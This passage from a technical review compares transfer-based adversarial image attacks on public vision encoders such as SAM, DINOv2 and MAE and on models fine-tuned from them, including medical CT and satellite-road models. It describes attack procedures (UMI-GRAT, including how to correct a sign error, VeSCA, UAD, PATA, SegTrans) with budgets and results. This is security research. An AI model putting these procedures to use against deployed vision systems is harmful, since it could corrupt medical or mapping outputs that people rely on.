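If $W$ is 768×768, it has 589,824 weights. At rank 8, $A$ is 8×768 and $B$ is 768×8, so the developer trains only 12,288 numbers. Correcting two such matrices in each of a ViT-B's twelve layers means training about 295,000 numbers, or 0.35% of the encoder's 85 million weights. A third option is to freeze the encoder and insert small trainable networks called adapters into its layers.

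LoRA limits the rank of the correction $BA$ but not its size. If an input vector is orthogonal to all eight rows of $A$, $BA$ maps it to zero, so the corrected matrix gives the same output as the original. These vectors form a subspace of at least 760 of the 768 input dimensions. In the remaining directions, the correction can be any size.

Suppose fine-tuning changes the encoder's Jacobian from $J$ to $J+\Delta J$. For a small perturbation,

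$$\|(J+\Delta J)\,\delta\|\;\ge\;\|J\delta\|-\|\Delta J\,\delta\|$$

If the perturbation moves the public encoder's features by 50, and fine-tuning alters that movement by at most 10, the new features still move by at least 40. A larger change to the weights can make this guarantee useless. Even when the features move, the new head trained by the developer may not respond to movement in that direction.

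### Pulfer and colleagues' comparison

Pulfer and colleagues adapted each of three encoders to ImageNet classification, once with rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices and once with full fine-tuning. They computed perturbations at 40 dB on the public versions and measured the adapted models' accuracy on Imagenette.

| Encoder | Attack | No fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
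| DINOv2 | Feature distortion | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| DINOv2 | Task-specific | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| MAE | Feature distortion | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MAE | Task-specific | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MSN | Feature distortion | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| MSN | Task-specific | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

LoRA recovers only 4 to 10 points of accuracy under feature distortion, which is far too little to be a defence. Full fine-tuning makes the attack nearly harmless. The exact damage is hard to state because the table doesn't include accuracies on clean images for the fine-tuned models. The frozen MAE encoder scored only 71.5 on clean images, and the fully fine-tuned version scores higher than that even under attack.

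The task-specific perturbations transfer better to every adapted model. The attacker computed them using a head trained on the same ImageNet classes that the adapted models predict, so it knew the task and used weights that differed only slightly from those of the adapted models.

All of this is classification. It doesn't show what happens to a segmentation or depth model after the same kinds of fine-tuning.

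### Full fine-tuning without protection

Other experiments found much higher transfer. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-Trained Adversarial Perturbations*, made universal perturbations for unknown fine-tuned models by raising the activations of a public encoder's early layers. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, computed a new perturbation for each image.

Their objective is the cosine similarity between each token and its clean version, averaged over all tokens so that no single token can absorb most of the attack. They then let the attack choose its layers:

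1. Attack the first layer for three steps. If the average similarity falls below 0.25, stop there.
2. Otherwise, attack all layers from a third of the way up to the last one together, for 20 steps.
3. Pick the four layers whose similarity fell most and attack only those, again starting from random noise.

The best layers to attack depend on how the encoder was trained. They were the early layers for MAE, the middle layers for DINO and the last layers for AugReg, a family of encoders trained with labels.

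Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B versions of these three encoders on ten classification datasets and attacked them at 10/255. The table shows the average error rate in percent. AdaptFormer is an adapter method.

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban and Dong, universal | 50.7 | 63.2 | 66.5 |
| ℓ2 feature distance at one layer (2018 method) | 82.5 | 85.8 | 92.5 |
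| Downstream Transfer Attack | 93.1 | 95.2 | 95.3 |

These figures include images that the models got wrong even without an attack. For full fine-tuning, the published clean accuracies average about 86%, which the strongest attack lowers to about 7%. Zheng and colleagues also tuned each attack's settings and reported the best result, but an attacker with no access to the target couldn't tune them this way.

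Full fine-tuning is safer than LoRA or AdaptFormer, but only by about two points against the strongest attack. One exception is SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the error rate with DINO was 37% after full fine-tuning, 78% after LoRA and 90% after AdaptFormer.

Zheng and colleagues investigated why the perturbations transfer by running the same images through the public and fine-tuned encoders and comparing the tokens at layer 8. The two encoders' tokens were more similar for attacked images than for clean ones. LoRA and adapters kept the features closer to the public encoder's than full fine-tuning did, which is consistent with the order of the error rates.

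The Downstream Transfer Attack paper reports one segmentation test, on a UPerNet model that its developers had fine-tuned on ADE20K from an MAE encoder. The mIoU fell from 48.1 to 24.0 with the 2018 method, 17.5 with Ban and Dong's universal perturbation and 15.5 with the Downstream Transfer Attack. The paper doesn't specify the type of fine-tuning, though developers of such models normally train all the weights. The strongest attack left about a third of the clean score, whereas EmbedAttack at 8/255 left almost none of the score of the frozen DINO and DINOv2 models on the same dataset. Fine-tuning may account for some of that difference, but UPerNet also has a much deeper decoder than a linear head.

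The attack lowered mean average precision from 51.5 to 35.6 on an object detector fine-tuned from MAE. The test perturbed only a 448×448 region in the top left corner of each image, so the result probably understates the risk to detectors.

### An attack on models built from SAM

Most of the evidence on dense prediction tasks concerns models fine-tuned from SAM. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) attacks three kinds of segmentation model using only Meta's public SAM. One outlines 13 types of organ in CT scans and uses a small SAM encoder with LoRA. The other two find shadows and camouflaged objects, and use the largest SAM encoder with adapters. Their developers had completely retrained the decoders, so an attack through SAM's original decoder would have targeted a component these models no longer used.

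The method, UMI-GRAT, begins by preparing a universal starting point offline, from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,000 of SAM's training images. For each image it makes two revised copies of the current pattern δ:

- For the first copy, it takes five gradient steps that increase the feature distance on that image.
- For the second, it looks for the smallest change to δ that pushes the feature distance past a fixed threshold.

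It then replaces δ with the average of the two copies and moves to the next image, going through the collection seven times. The first copy moves δ towards a pattern that a few more steps can turn into a strong attack, and the second moves it towards one that already works on most images.

To perturb an image, the attacker first adapts the pattern to it with a single gradient step. This step is meant to bring the image's average features closer to those of natural photographs, which matters for images unlike them, such as CT scans. As printed, the step has the wrong sign and would move the features further away, so anyone implementing it has to reverse the sign. Ten more steps of 2 grey levels each follow, with the perturbation limited to 10 grey levels.

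Those ten steps use a corrected objective. Xia and colleagues treat the encoder as a chain of $m$ modules and write the fine-tuned version of each as the original $f_i$ plus an unknown change $h_i$. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker would like to follow contains the product of all the terms $\nabla f_i+\nabla h_i$, but the public encoder supplies only the product of the $\nabla f_i$. With two modules, and treating the gradients as plain numbers, the missing part is

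$$\nabla f_1\nabla h_2+\nabla h_1\nabla f_2+\nabla h_1\nabla h_2$$

The attacker can't compute any of this, so UMI-GRAT substitutes random noise for the unknown changes. The resulting loss is

$$L_{GR}=\Big\|\Delta_m+\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\varepsilon_i\,\Delta_i\Big\|$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the feature change at module $i$, $\Delta_m$ is the change at the final output and $\varepsilon_i$ is Gaussian noise. Each step therefore combines the final distortion with a random mixture of distortions from earlier layers. A perturbation that works under many such mixtures should depend less on the exact weights of the public encoder.

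The derivation only motivates this loss. It assumes that fine-tuning acts like random noise scaled to the existing gradients, which nobody has shown. The simplification also drops the later modules from each noise term, and a strict first-order expansion would keep them. The case for the correction is that it works, at least on two of the three tasks:

| Attack on the public SAM encoder | CT scans, Dice | Shadows, balanced error (%) | Camouflaged objects, structure score |
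|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.883 |
| Plain feature distance, with momentum | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 |
| Universal starting point added | 37.54 | 4.72 | 0.361 |
| Gradient correction added | 6.34 | 8.07 | 0.369 |
| Both added (UMI-GRAT) | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 |

The Dice score is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by their combined size. The structure score measures how well the predicted shape matches the true one. Higher scores are better, so an attacker tries to lower both.

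On CT scans, the gradient correction accounts for nearly all of the attack's effect. The starting point adds little, perhaps because it comes from the largest SAM encoder and the medical model uses the smallest. The best rival attack left a Dice score of 25.7 on these scans.

On camouflaged objects, plain feature distortion is already enough, and neither addition matters much. Xia and colleagues attribute this to camouflaged animals appearing in natural photographs and to the task of finding them resembling SAM's original task, whereas CT scans and shadow detection are further from it. They also measured how far plain perturbations moved each model's features. The public encoder's features moved much further than those of the CT and shadow models, but only slightly further than those of the camouflaged-object model.

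The attack's effect on shadow detection is smaller than it looks. The balanced error rate averages the error rates on shadow and non-shadow pixels, so a model that labels no pixels as shadow scores 50%. At 12.46%, the model's accuracy on the two kinds of pixels still averages about 87.5%. Combining UMI-GRAT with another attack, PGN, raised the error to 33.98%, but five repeated runs of that combination on a subset of the data averaged 16.41%.

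The shadow and camouflage models both use the largest SAM encoder with the same kind of adapter, but the plain attack severely degrades only one of them. So the type of fine-tuning evidently doesn't determine how well a perturbation transfers.

### VeSCA and the claimed 12.7%

*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses only SAM's encoder. Its attack, VeSCA, looks for a region of damaging images instead of a single image, on the theory that a region is more likely to overlap with the region of images that damage the fine-tuned model.

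VeSCA builds the region from simplices. A simplex is the set of all weighted averages of a few corner points, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices. VeSCA's complex has four simplices with four corners each, and every corner is a perturbed copy of the image.

1. To find the first corner, the attack moves the image's features away from their clean values and towards the average features of 40 of SAM's training images. Like UMI-GRAT's adaptation step, this is meant to make unusual images look more familiar to SAM.
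2. The attack cuts this corner image into patches, rotates and rearranges them, and uses the results as the first corners of the other three simplices.
3. It adds further corners one at a time. Each starts at the centre of the existing corners, then takes ten steps that increase the average feature distance at random points in the simplex. From the third corner onwards, the objective also rewards a larger volume.
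4. Finally, it picks a random point in the complex by averaging one simplex's corners with random weights.

A weighted average of images within the budget is also within the budget, so it needs no further adjustment to fit. Its perturbation can be fainter than those of the corners, because the corners' perturbations partly cancel where their signs differ.

The tests used five datasets and a budget of 10. According to the paper, the targets include original, adapter-tuned and fully fine-tuned SAM encoders. Two targets use adapters and Grounded SAM uses the original encoder, so SAM-Road, which maps roads in satellite images, must be the fully fine-tuned one.

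| Target and dataset | Measure | Clean | Plain feature distance | UMI-GRAT | VeSCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow-SAM, ISTD | Balanced error (%) | 1.01 | 3.01 | 11.96 | 13.23 |
| Camouflaged-SAM, CAMO | Structure score | 0.847 | 0.372 | 0.335 | 0.316 |
| Camouflaged-SAM, CHAMELEON | Structure score | 0.896 | 0.342 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| SAM-Road, CityScale | Recall (%) | 67.9 | 34.1 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
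| Grounded SAM, SegInW | Mean average precision | 51.3 | 42.1 | 32.8 | 28.9 |

VeSCA's abstract claims a 12.7% improvement over earlier attacks, but that figure comes from a single result, SAM-Road's recall (the share of true roads it finds). Recall is 20.045 under VeSCA and 22.964 under UMI-GRAT, which is 2.9 points, or 12.7%, lower under VeSCA. VeSCA removes about 6.5% more recall than UMI-GRAT does. On the other measures, its relative lead over the best rival ranges from 1.2% to 10.6%.

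VeSCA also uses more computation per image. With ten steps per corner, it needs about 130 updates, while UMI-GRAT needs ten plus the adaptation step. However, UMI-GRAT has a long offline stage that VeSCA avoids.

It's unclear whether the attack's success comes from the simplices. In tests on shadow detection, the full method produced an error of 13.2%. Removing only the pull towards SAM's training images cut this to 6.3%, and removing only the patch shuffling cut it to 11.5%. Every version in that comparison included the simplices, so the tests don't show what a plain attack with the same starting point would achieve.

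The SAM-Road row is more relevant to fine-tuning than the 12.7% figure. Plain feature distortion halves SAM-Road's recall, even though its developers apparently retrained the whole encoder on satellite images, which are quite unlike ordinary photographs. Recall is an incomplete measure, though, because a model that marked everything as road would score 100%. Grounded SAM keeps more of its score even though its SAM encoder is unchanged, probably because a separate detector, which these attacks don't target, supplies the locations for SAM to segment.

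### Why the results disagree

The CT, shadow and camouflage results agree with Pulfer and colleagues, who also found that perturbations still work after LoRA fine-tuning. The two classification studies conflict on full fine-tuning. Both use the same type of MAE encoder, but its fully fine-tuned version keeps 87.3% accuracy in one study and misclassifies 94.8% of images in the other.

The most obvious difference is the perturbation budget. Zheng and colleagues and both papers on SAM allow changes of up to 10 grey levels, while Pulfer and colleagues aim for 40 dB. A perturbation that changes every pixel by the full 10 levels has 15 times the energy of one at 40 dB.

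The choice of layer also matters, at least for MAE. On CIFAR-10, the 2018 method applied to layer 8 gave the fully fine-tuned MAE model an error rate of 33%, while the Downstream Transfer Attack, which favours MAE's early layers, gave 90% at the same budget. The two attacks also measure distance differently, but Ban and Dong's universal perturbation, which targets early layers too, reached 90% as well. Pulfer and colleagues found that attacking the last layer worked best on a frozen DINOv2, but that advantage may not carry over once fine-tuning has changed the later layers. UMI-GRAT may benefit from its random mixture of layers for the same reason.

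Pulfer and colleagues' encoders may also have moved further from the public weights during fine-tuning, because ImageNet has over a million training images and most of the datasets in the other study are far smaller. Full fine-tuning lets every weight change, but a brief run at a low learning rate could still leave an encoder closer to the original than a large LoRA correction would.

Budget and layer together probably explain much of the gap, but no experiment seems to have tested this. Such an experiment would run both attacks at both budgets on one set of fully fine-tuned models and record how far fine-tuning had moved the weights. Until then, developers shouldn't rely on full fine-tuning for protection, because an attacker can choose a larger budget or an earlier layer.

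### Medical and remote-sensing models in 2026

No 2026 study appears to have repeated these attacks on versions of SAM fine-tuned for medical or satellite images. Recent work on image encoders mostly assumes that attacks transfer to fine-tuned models. Lei and colleagues require their attack to persist after fine-tuning, and *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* assumes that the attacker's perturbations persist too, but both deal mainly with classification.

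The nearest medical work, *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), attacks private models adapted from public encoders of EEG signals (brain recordings), without querying those models. It concludes that keeping the adapted weights secret doesn't necessarily prevent such attacks. It assumes the attacker has the correct label for each recording and some reference data, which is more than a feature-distortion attacker has.

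*Are Vision Foundation Models Foundational for Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation?* (2026) trains segmentation models on frozen encoders and on encoders with LoRA, keeping the head, loss and training schedule the same. It contains no attacks, but attacking such a matched pair would isolate the effect of LoRA on segmentation. Comparisons between models derived from SAM can't isolate this effect because their tasks, decoders and encoder sizes also differ.

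## Transfer to independently trained models

A fine-tuned encoder tends to inherit some weaknesses from the public weights it starts from, whereas an encoder trained from scratch shares no weights with the attacker's copy. At 40 dB, a perturbation that ruins one encoder's output usually has little effect on another's. Larger perturbations and a different way of computing the gradient greatly improve transfer in classification tests, but there is less evidence for segmentation, and the main transfer studies don't cover depth estimation.

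### Why two encoders can have different weak spots

A small perturbation δ moves the source encoder's features by about $J_s\delta$ and the target encoder's by about $J_t\delta$, where $J_s$ and $J_t$ are the encoders' Jacobians. The attacker can maximise only the length of $J_s\delta$, but the damage depends on $J_t\delta$.

Transfer depends on whether the same patterns of pixel changes have a large effect in both encoders, so that $J_s^{\top}J_s$ and $J_t^{\top}J_t$ amplify similar directions. The two feature spaces don't have to look alike. For example, if $R$ rotates every feature vector of an encoder, all distances stay the same, because $(RJ)^{\top}(RJ)=J^{\top}J$.

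Training doesn't guarantee that a perturbation made for one encoder will affect another. It shapes how an encoder responds to photographs, so two encoders that respond alike to every photograph can still respond differently to a faint pattern that no photograph contains. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, which leaves room for many such patterns. If the two encoders' most sensitive directions were unrelated, the cosine between them would typically be about 0.003, and a perturbation along the first encoder's direction would affect the second about as much as random noise of the same size.

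Real encoders share some weaknesses because they learn from similar photographs and often have the same architecture. But maximising feature distance on the source encoder won't necessarily find the shared weaknesses. Suppose the source multiplies pattern A by 10 and pattern B by 4, while the target multiplies A by 1 and B by 4. The attacker picks A because it moves the source's features the most, but A moves the target's features by only 1, while B would have moved them by 4.

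He, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, compare poor transfer to overfitting. The source model corresponds to the training data and the target model to the test data, so methods that help a network generalise should also help a perturbation transfer. In one of their examples, PGD on the segmentation network DeepLabV3 ruins that network's output but fails against the closely related DeepLabV3+. They also found that DAG, the 2017 attack on segmentation, transferred well only between copies of the same architecture trained on different datasets.

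### Eighteen encoders at 40 dB

Pulfer and colleagues ran the broadest test of transfer between encoders. They computed perturbations on each of their 18 encoders and tried them on the other 17, giving 306 source-target pairs. Each target had a classification head, tested on Imagenette, and a segmentation head, tested on Pascal VOC.

The reported transfer between independently trained models was moderate. DINO and MSN were the most susceptible targets, but no clear pattern explained which pairs of models a perturbation would transfer between. Transfer was more likely between two sizes of the same model family, though even that was inconsistent. Task-specific attacks had the same problem, so it isn't specific to feature distortion.

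Transfer is harder to judge for segmentation because the paper bases its conclusions on relative efficiency averaged over classification and segmentation. An average of 40% could mean 40% on each task, or 80% on classification and 0% on segmentation. The paper also publishes a separate matrix of mIoU scores for segmentation, which is a better guide than the averaged matrix for choosing a source encoder to attack segmentation.

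Pulfer and colleagues also offer some visual evidence for dense tasks, showing that perturbations computed on MSN shift DINO's attention maps. They suspect that such shifts could harm segmentation and detection models built on DINO, but MSN and DINO are two of the most susceptible model families.

### A larger budget and transformed images

In a second test, Pulfer and colleagues allowed perturbations at 32 dB, which have about 6.3 times the energy of those at 40 dB. The source was the ViT-B version of iBOT, an encoder whose training combines DINO's method with predicting hidden patches. They compared three ways of optimising the perturbation:

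- Plain PGD.
- MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, so each step follows a running average of past gradients.
- SIA, the attack on randomly transformed copies described earlier, which transforms each block of the image separately.

The table shows classification accuracy on Imagenette. All four encoders are ViT-B.

| Attack computed on iBOT | iBOT | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.5 |
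| PGD, feature distortion | 0.1 | 75.1 | 49.5 | 85.5 |
| PGD, task-specific | 5.5 | 63.3 | 44.3 | 83.1 |
| MI-FGSM, feature distortion | 5.1 | 50.5 | 38.3 | 80.0 |
| MI-FGSM, task-specific | 5.5 | 42.8 | 33.1 | 69.4 |
| SIA, feature distortion | 0.5 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 39.2 |
| SIA, task-specific | 2.5 | 20.7 | 17.6 | 42.1 |

With plain PGD, feature distortion lowers iBOT's accuracy to 0.1% but takes only 5 points off DINOv2's, even at this larger budget. SIA lowers DINOv2's accuracy by 51 points at the same PSNR, so its advantage can't come from a larger perturbation. It is also almost as effective as plain PGD on iBOT itself, where accuracy is 0.5%.

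The ranking of the two objectives also changes. Task-specific perturbations transfer better with PGD and MI-FGSM, but with SIA, feature distortion is ahead on all three targets by 3 to 4 points. This may be because a feature distance offers many more ways to exploit the source model's peculiarities than a class label does, and SIA's random transformations remove most of them. A pattern that only works at one exact alignment with the pixels stops working when it is shifted, flipped or resized.

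Other transformations follow the same logic. He and colleagues describe two in common use. Input diversity resizes the image to a random size and pads it with zeros before computing the gradient. Translation invariance approximates an attack on many shifted copies by blurring the gradient with a kernel $W$:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(W*\nabla_xL(x^t))\big)$$

The asterisk stands for convolution. Blurring favours smooth patterns over ones that change from pixel to pixel.

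The 32 dB test covers only classification. Segmentation requires each token to be right, so a perturbation that fools a classifier may leave large parts of a label map intact. No one seems to have tested SIA with a feature distance against segmentation on an unseen encoder.

### Aiming at a deformed copy of the image

There is more evidence for promptable segmentation. In *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, Lu, Yang and Wang (2024) wanted perturbations that would keep any model from segmenting an image. They first compared two older feature attacks. TAP pushes features away from their clean values, and AA pulls them towards those of another image. On 100 images, both attacks changed the source model's features. AA changed the features of a second model, similar in design and training, by about as much, while TAP hardly changed them.

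Their explanation is that a direction towards a real image is meaningful across models, whereas a direction that only leads away from the clean features may amount to noise for the target. They describe this as moving along the image manifold, the set of natural-looking images, rather than off it. They expected the difference to be larger for SAM than for classifiers, because a classifier's features are organised around classes and almost any large movement brings in features of some other class.

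Because a random photograph may be laid out much like the original, their attack, UAD, builds a target from the picture itself.

1. A flow field assigns a movement to every pixel, which bends and shifts the image. The attack optimises several flow fields and combines their results in patches.
2. One loss term rewards a low structural similarity to the original. Others keep the movements smooth, so that textures and parts of objects stay recognisable.
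3. Some deformed images are out of reach for a small perturbation. At each of 40 deformation steps, the attack makes a trial perturbation with four gradient steps and favours deformations whose features the trial can approach.
4. The attack then fixes the deformed image and spends 40 more steps moving the real perturbation's features towards it.

This adds up to roughly 240 gradient computations, about six times as many as a plain 40-step attack.

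Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on SAM-B, the smallest SAM, at 8/255 and tested them on 1,000 images with 98,875 masks. SAM-L and SAM-H are the larger versions. FastSAM has a different architecture and was trained on 2% of SAM's data. The table gives mIoU against the annotated masks, in percent.

| Attack computed on SAM-B | SAM-B | SAM-L | SAM-H | FastSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM, many clicks | 68.07 | 77.14 | 78.71 | 38.13 |
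| TAP (away from clean features) | 63.49 | 75.12 | 77.36 | 37.67 |
| AA (towards another image) | 61.06 | 70.70 | 72.87 | 32.64 |
| PATA | 61.36 | 70.81 | 73.07 | 32.74 |
| PATA++ | 61.54 | 71.02 | 73.16 | 32.85 |
| UAD | 51.53 | 66.07 | 68.96 | 28.83 |

The paper reports no scores for the clean versions of these images, so the table shows which attacks do more damage but not how much each one does. FastSAM's low scores are especially hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues say its small training set makes it fragile, but some of its masks may not match the annotations even on clean images.

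AA beats TAP by 2.4 points on the source model and by 4.4 to 5.0 points on the others, which supports the claim that moving towards an image helps transfer. UAD beats AA by 9.5 points on the source model but by only 3.8 to 4.6 points on the others, so deforming the target makes the attack stronger overall but does not increase the share of its strength that transfers.

Using a larger source model didn't help. Perturbations from SAM-L left SAM-H at 68.98, practically the same as those from SAM-B. Attacking SAM-B and SAM-L together lowered SAM-L from 66.07 to 59.67, but SAM-H only to 68.35, so the ensemble mainly helped against the models it included. Input diversity and momentum, which are meant to improve transfer, made UAD slightly less effective against both larger SAMs, and only momentum gave a small gain on FastSAM. The attack didn't transfer to SEEM, the promptable model that also predicts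 classes. Lu and colleagues think SEEM's features contain much more information about classes, because its training data came with class labels.

### Relative feature strength

PATA and PATA++ come from an earlier explanation of transfer in *Black-Box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* (Zheng, Zhang and Hao, 2023). PATA matches the embedding of a chosen image by minimizing the mean squared difference. The attack succeeds when SAM returns the chosen image's mask, so a higher mIoU is better for the attacker. PATA reached an mIoU of 75.7 on SAM-B, the model used to compute the perturbations.

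They suspected that the copied features transfer badly because they are weak. To measure strength, they add the attacked image to an unrelated one, pass the sum through the encoder, and check which of the two it resembles more:

$$fd=\cos(f_{\text{adv}},f_{\text{mix}})-\cos(f_{\text{com}},f_{\text{mix}})$$

Here $f_{\text{adv}}$, $f_{\text{com}}$ and $f_{\text{mix}}$ are the features of the attacked image, the competing image and the sum of the two images. If the similarities are 0.5 and 0.7, $fd$ is −0.2 and the competing image dominates. Before the attack, $fd$ should average about zero, because both images are ordinary photographs. $fd$ fell as PATA ran, so the more closely an image's features matched its target's on SAM-B, the more easily another image could dominate it.

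PATA+ adds a term that rewards a higher $fd$, computed with several other photographs. PATA++ is cheaper and uses a single random crop of the attacked image as the competitor, changing it at every step. With 100 images and a budget of 8/255, the match with the chosen image's mask on the larger models was:

| Attack computed on SAM-B | SAM-L | SAM-H |
|---|---|---|
| PATA | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| PATA with momentum | 22.8 | 21.0 |
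| PATA with translation invariance | 27.1 | 25.2 |
| PATA+ | 29.5 | 25.9 |
| PATA++ | 30.9 | 26.6 |
| PATA++ with translation invariance | 33.5 | 30.2 |

Momentum lowered both $fd$ and transfer, which fits the explanation. But even the best score is less than half of what PATA achieves on its own source model. A failed attack can also score above zero, because two unrelated masks can overlap by chance. Giving the new term ten times its chosen weight reduced the scores to 14.2 and 13.3, so a complete failure may score about that much.

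### Testing the two explanations

The comparison by Lu and colleagues incidentally tests relative feature strength. If stronger features transfer better, PATA++ should do more damage than PATA on the unseen models. It did slightly less on all of them, by 0.1 to 0.2 points. The two papers measure different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A dominant feature may help produce the chosen mask without destroying the original one more thoroughly. But there is little evidence that relative feature strength explains untargeted damage.

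Strength also can't fully explain how well targeted attacks transfer. On average, $fd$ is higher before PATA starts, when there is no attack to transfer, than at any point in the run. At best, strength matters among perturbations that already imitate the target well.

The manifold explanation does better, but the evidence for it may depend on a weak version of the untargeted attack, TAP. TAP left SAM-B at 63.5 even though SAM-B supplied the gradients. Croce and Hein also pushed features away, at the same budget, and left the largest SAM at 7.3. The images and the number of steps differ, but a gap that large suggests the untargeted attack could have been much stronger in this comparison. A well-tuned version might transfer better, or it might only overfit the source model more.

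In the main text of the UAD paper, the final stage both pulls features towards the deformed image and pushes them away from the original. The printed algorithm includes only the pull. If the experiments used both terms, the attack that transferred best included the kind of push that is supposed to transfer badly.

Pulfer and colleagues' results with SIA also count against a strict version of the claim. SIA has no target image and only pushes features away, yet it brought DINOv2 down to 39.2%. So an untargeted attack can transfer if something stops it from exploiting peculiarities of the source model. A target image may do this, and so may random transformations. Transformations did not help UAD, perhaps because its target image already had the same effect, or because resizing the whole image works less well than transforming it block by block.

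Work on classifiers suggests the opposite of the manifold idea. He and colleagues base a method on the observation that images in low-density regions (those unlike natural images) transfer better than images in high-density regions. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because natural images are the same whichever encoder is used, so moving away from all of them is different from moving away from one image's features in one encoder. One experiment comparing TAP, AA and a density-based attack on the same encoders, each attack with and without SIA, would settle the question.

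### SegTrans and segmentation networks with labels

*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attacks conventional segmentation networks using the correct label of every pixel. It maximises cross-entropy through the source network's head, so the attack is task-specific. The paper is still useful here because its explanation for poor transfer concerns dense prediction in general.

The first part of that explanation is that segmentation networks use context. A network can recognise a motorcycle partly by the person riding it, so if a perturbation damages the motorcycle's features, the network may still recover the label from the rider. In their tests, blacking out the background made attacks more successful, but this isn't conclusive because it also removes clues that the network uses on clean images. The second part is that perturbations overfit to the source network. Heat maps show that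 different networks rely on different regions of the same picture, so a perturbation tuned to one network's regions may miss another's.

SegTrans deals with both by hiding most of the image. At each iteration, it makes five masked copies and sums their losses. To make each copy, it divides the image into 16 cells, keeps one random 32×32 square in each cell and sets everything else to black. In a 512×512 image, each copy would show about 6% of the pixels, so the perturbation has to work without the surrounding context.

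The main comparison used a budget of 8/255. On Pascal VOC, with FCN as the source and DeepLabV3+ as the target, PGD lowered the target's mIoU from 75.6 to 37.7 and SegTrans lowered it to 13.0. Across twelve combinations of source, target and dataset, SegTrans lowered mIoU by 8.55 points more than EBAD, which combines several source models and is the strongest earlier attack according to the paper.

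Part of that lead comes from a larger perturbation. All the attacks have the same cap, but SegTrans averages 30.6 dB and EBAD about 37.8 dB, so SegTrans's perturbations have about five times the energy. MI-FGSM is a fairer comparison at about 32 dB, and SegTrans still removes 9.8 points more on average, which suggests that the masking also helps.

The choice of source model matters in Song and colleagues' results, although they conclude that it has little effect. The table gives the mIoU on Pascal VOC of one target, DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 encoder, under SegTrans perturbations from each of six sources.

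| Source architecture | MobileNet encoder | ResNet-50 encoder | ResNet-101 encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 40.6 | 13.0 | 2.1 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 50.7 | 16.8 | 5.1 (the target itself) |

For transfer, sharing an encoder matters far more than sharing a segmentation architecture. Attacks computed on FCN with the target's ResNet-101 encoder do slightly more damage than attacks computed on the target itself, while attacks computed on DeepLabV3+ with a MobileNet encoder leave the target with two thirds of its score.

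Developers of such networks normally initialize ResNet encoders with the same public ImageNet weights. If they did so here, the right-hand column shows transfer between two fine-tuned versions of one encoder, and only the other two columns involve separately trained encoders. Reports of high transfer "between segmentation models" need checking for shared initial weights.

SegTrans's masking doesn't depend on labels. An attacker could mask the image in the same way and maximise the distance between patch tokens, but the paper doesn't try it.

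### Attacks that need no pretrained task encoder

If the source model's peculiarities limit transfer, an attacker could train a source with fewer of them. In *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2022) train a small autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it) from scratch. They rotate each training image or shuffle its pieces, add a weak adversarial perturbation, and train the autoencoder to restore the original. This requires no labels and as few as 20 images.

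To attack a new image $x$, they maximise the restoration error,

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|F(T(x'))-x\|^2$$

where $T$ is the rotation or shuffle and $F$ the autoencoder. The objective contains neither a task head nor features from the victim's encoder.

The adversarial training has to be mild. With jigsaw training, average accuracy on seven ImageNet classifiers after the attack was 24.8% when training perturbations were limited to 2/255, and 35.9% at 8/255. An earlier method without adversarial training left accuracy at 43.7%. This fits the idea that some weaknesses are specific to one network. A little adversarial training may remove them, while too much makes the source network so smooth that it gives the attacker little useful signal.

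To test other tasks, Malik and colleagues trained autoencoders on 40,000 to 79,000 unlabelled pictures from a collection of paintings, a collection of comics or COCO. They attacked the object detector DETR and video segmentation with DINO, scored by the Jaccard index (also called IoU).

| Training pictures, and task | Detection, mean average precision | Video segmentation, Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
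| No attack | 39.7 | 61.8 |
| COCO, rotation | 14.6 | 48.9 |
| COCO, jigsaw | 14.5 | 46.6 |
| Paintings, rotation | 11.9 | 46.9 |
| Paintings, jigsaw | 14.0 | 48.5 |
| Comics, rotation | 13.3 | 47.8 |
| Comics, jigsaw | 20.8 | 51.7 |

A network trained only on paintings can severely degrade a detector used on photographs. Segmentation degrades less, keeping at least three quarters of its score. DINO's video test may favor the defender, since the usual method copies labels from one frame to similar patches in the next, and the patches can still match if a perturbation distorts both frames in a similar way.

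The budget in these tests was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 25.5 grey levels. A perturbation that uses all of it has ten times the energy of one at 8/255. Lowering the budget to 0.08 in the jigsaw test on seven classifiers raised average accuracy after the attack from 24.8% to 39.1%, so the method would probably be far less effective at 8/255. The 20-image version is also laborious, because each autoencoder serves only its own 20 images, so 5,000 test images require 250 autoencoders.

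A newer approach uses no victim model. *A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate the gradient of $p(x)$, the density of natural images at $x$. This gradient shows how to change each pixel to make the image more or less natural. The attack changes the pixels in the direction of lower density.

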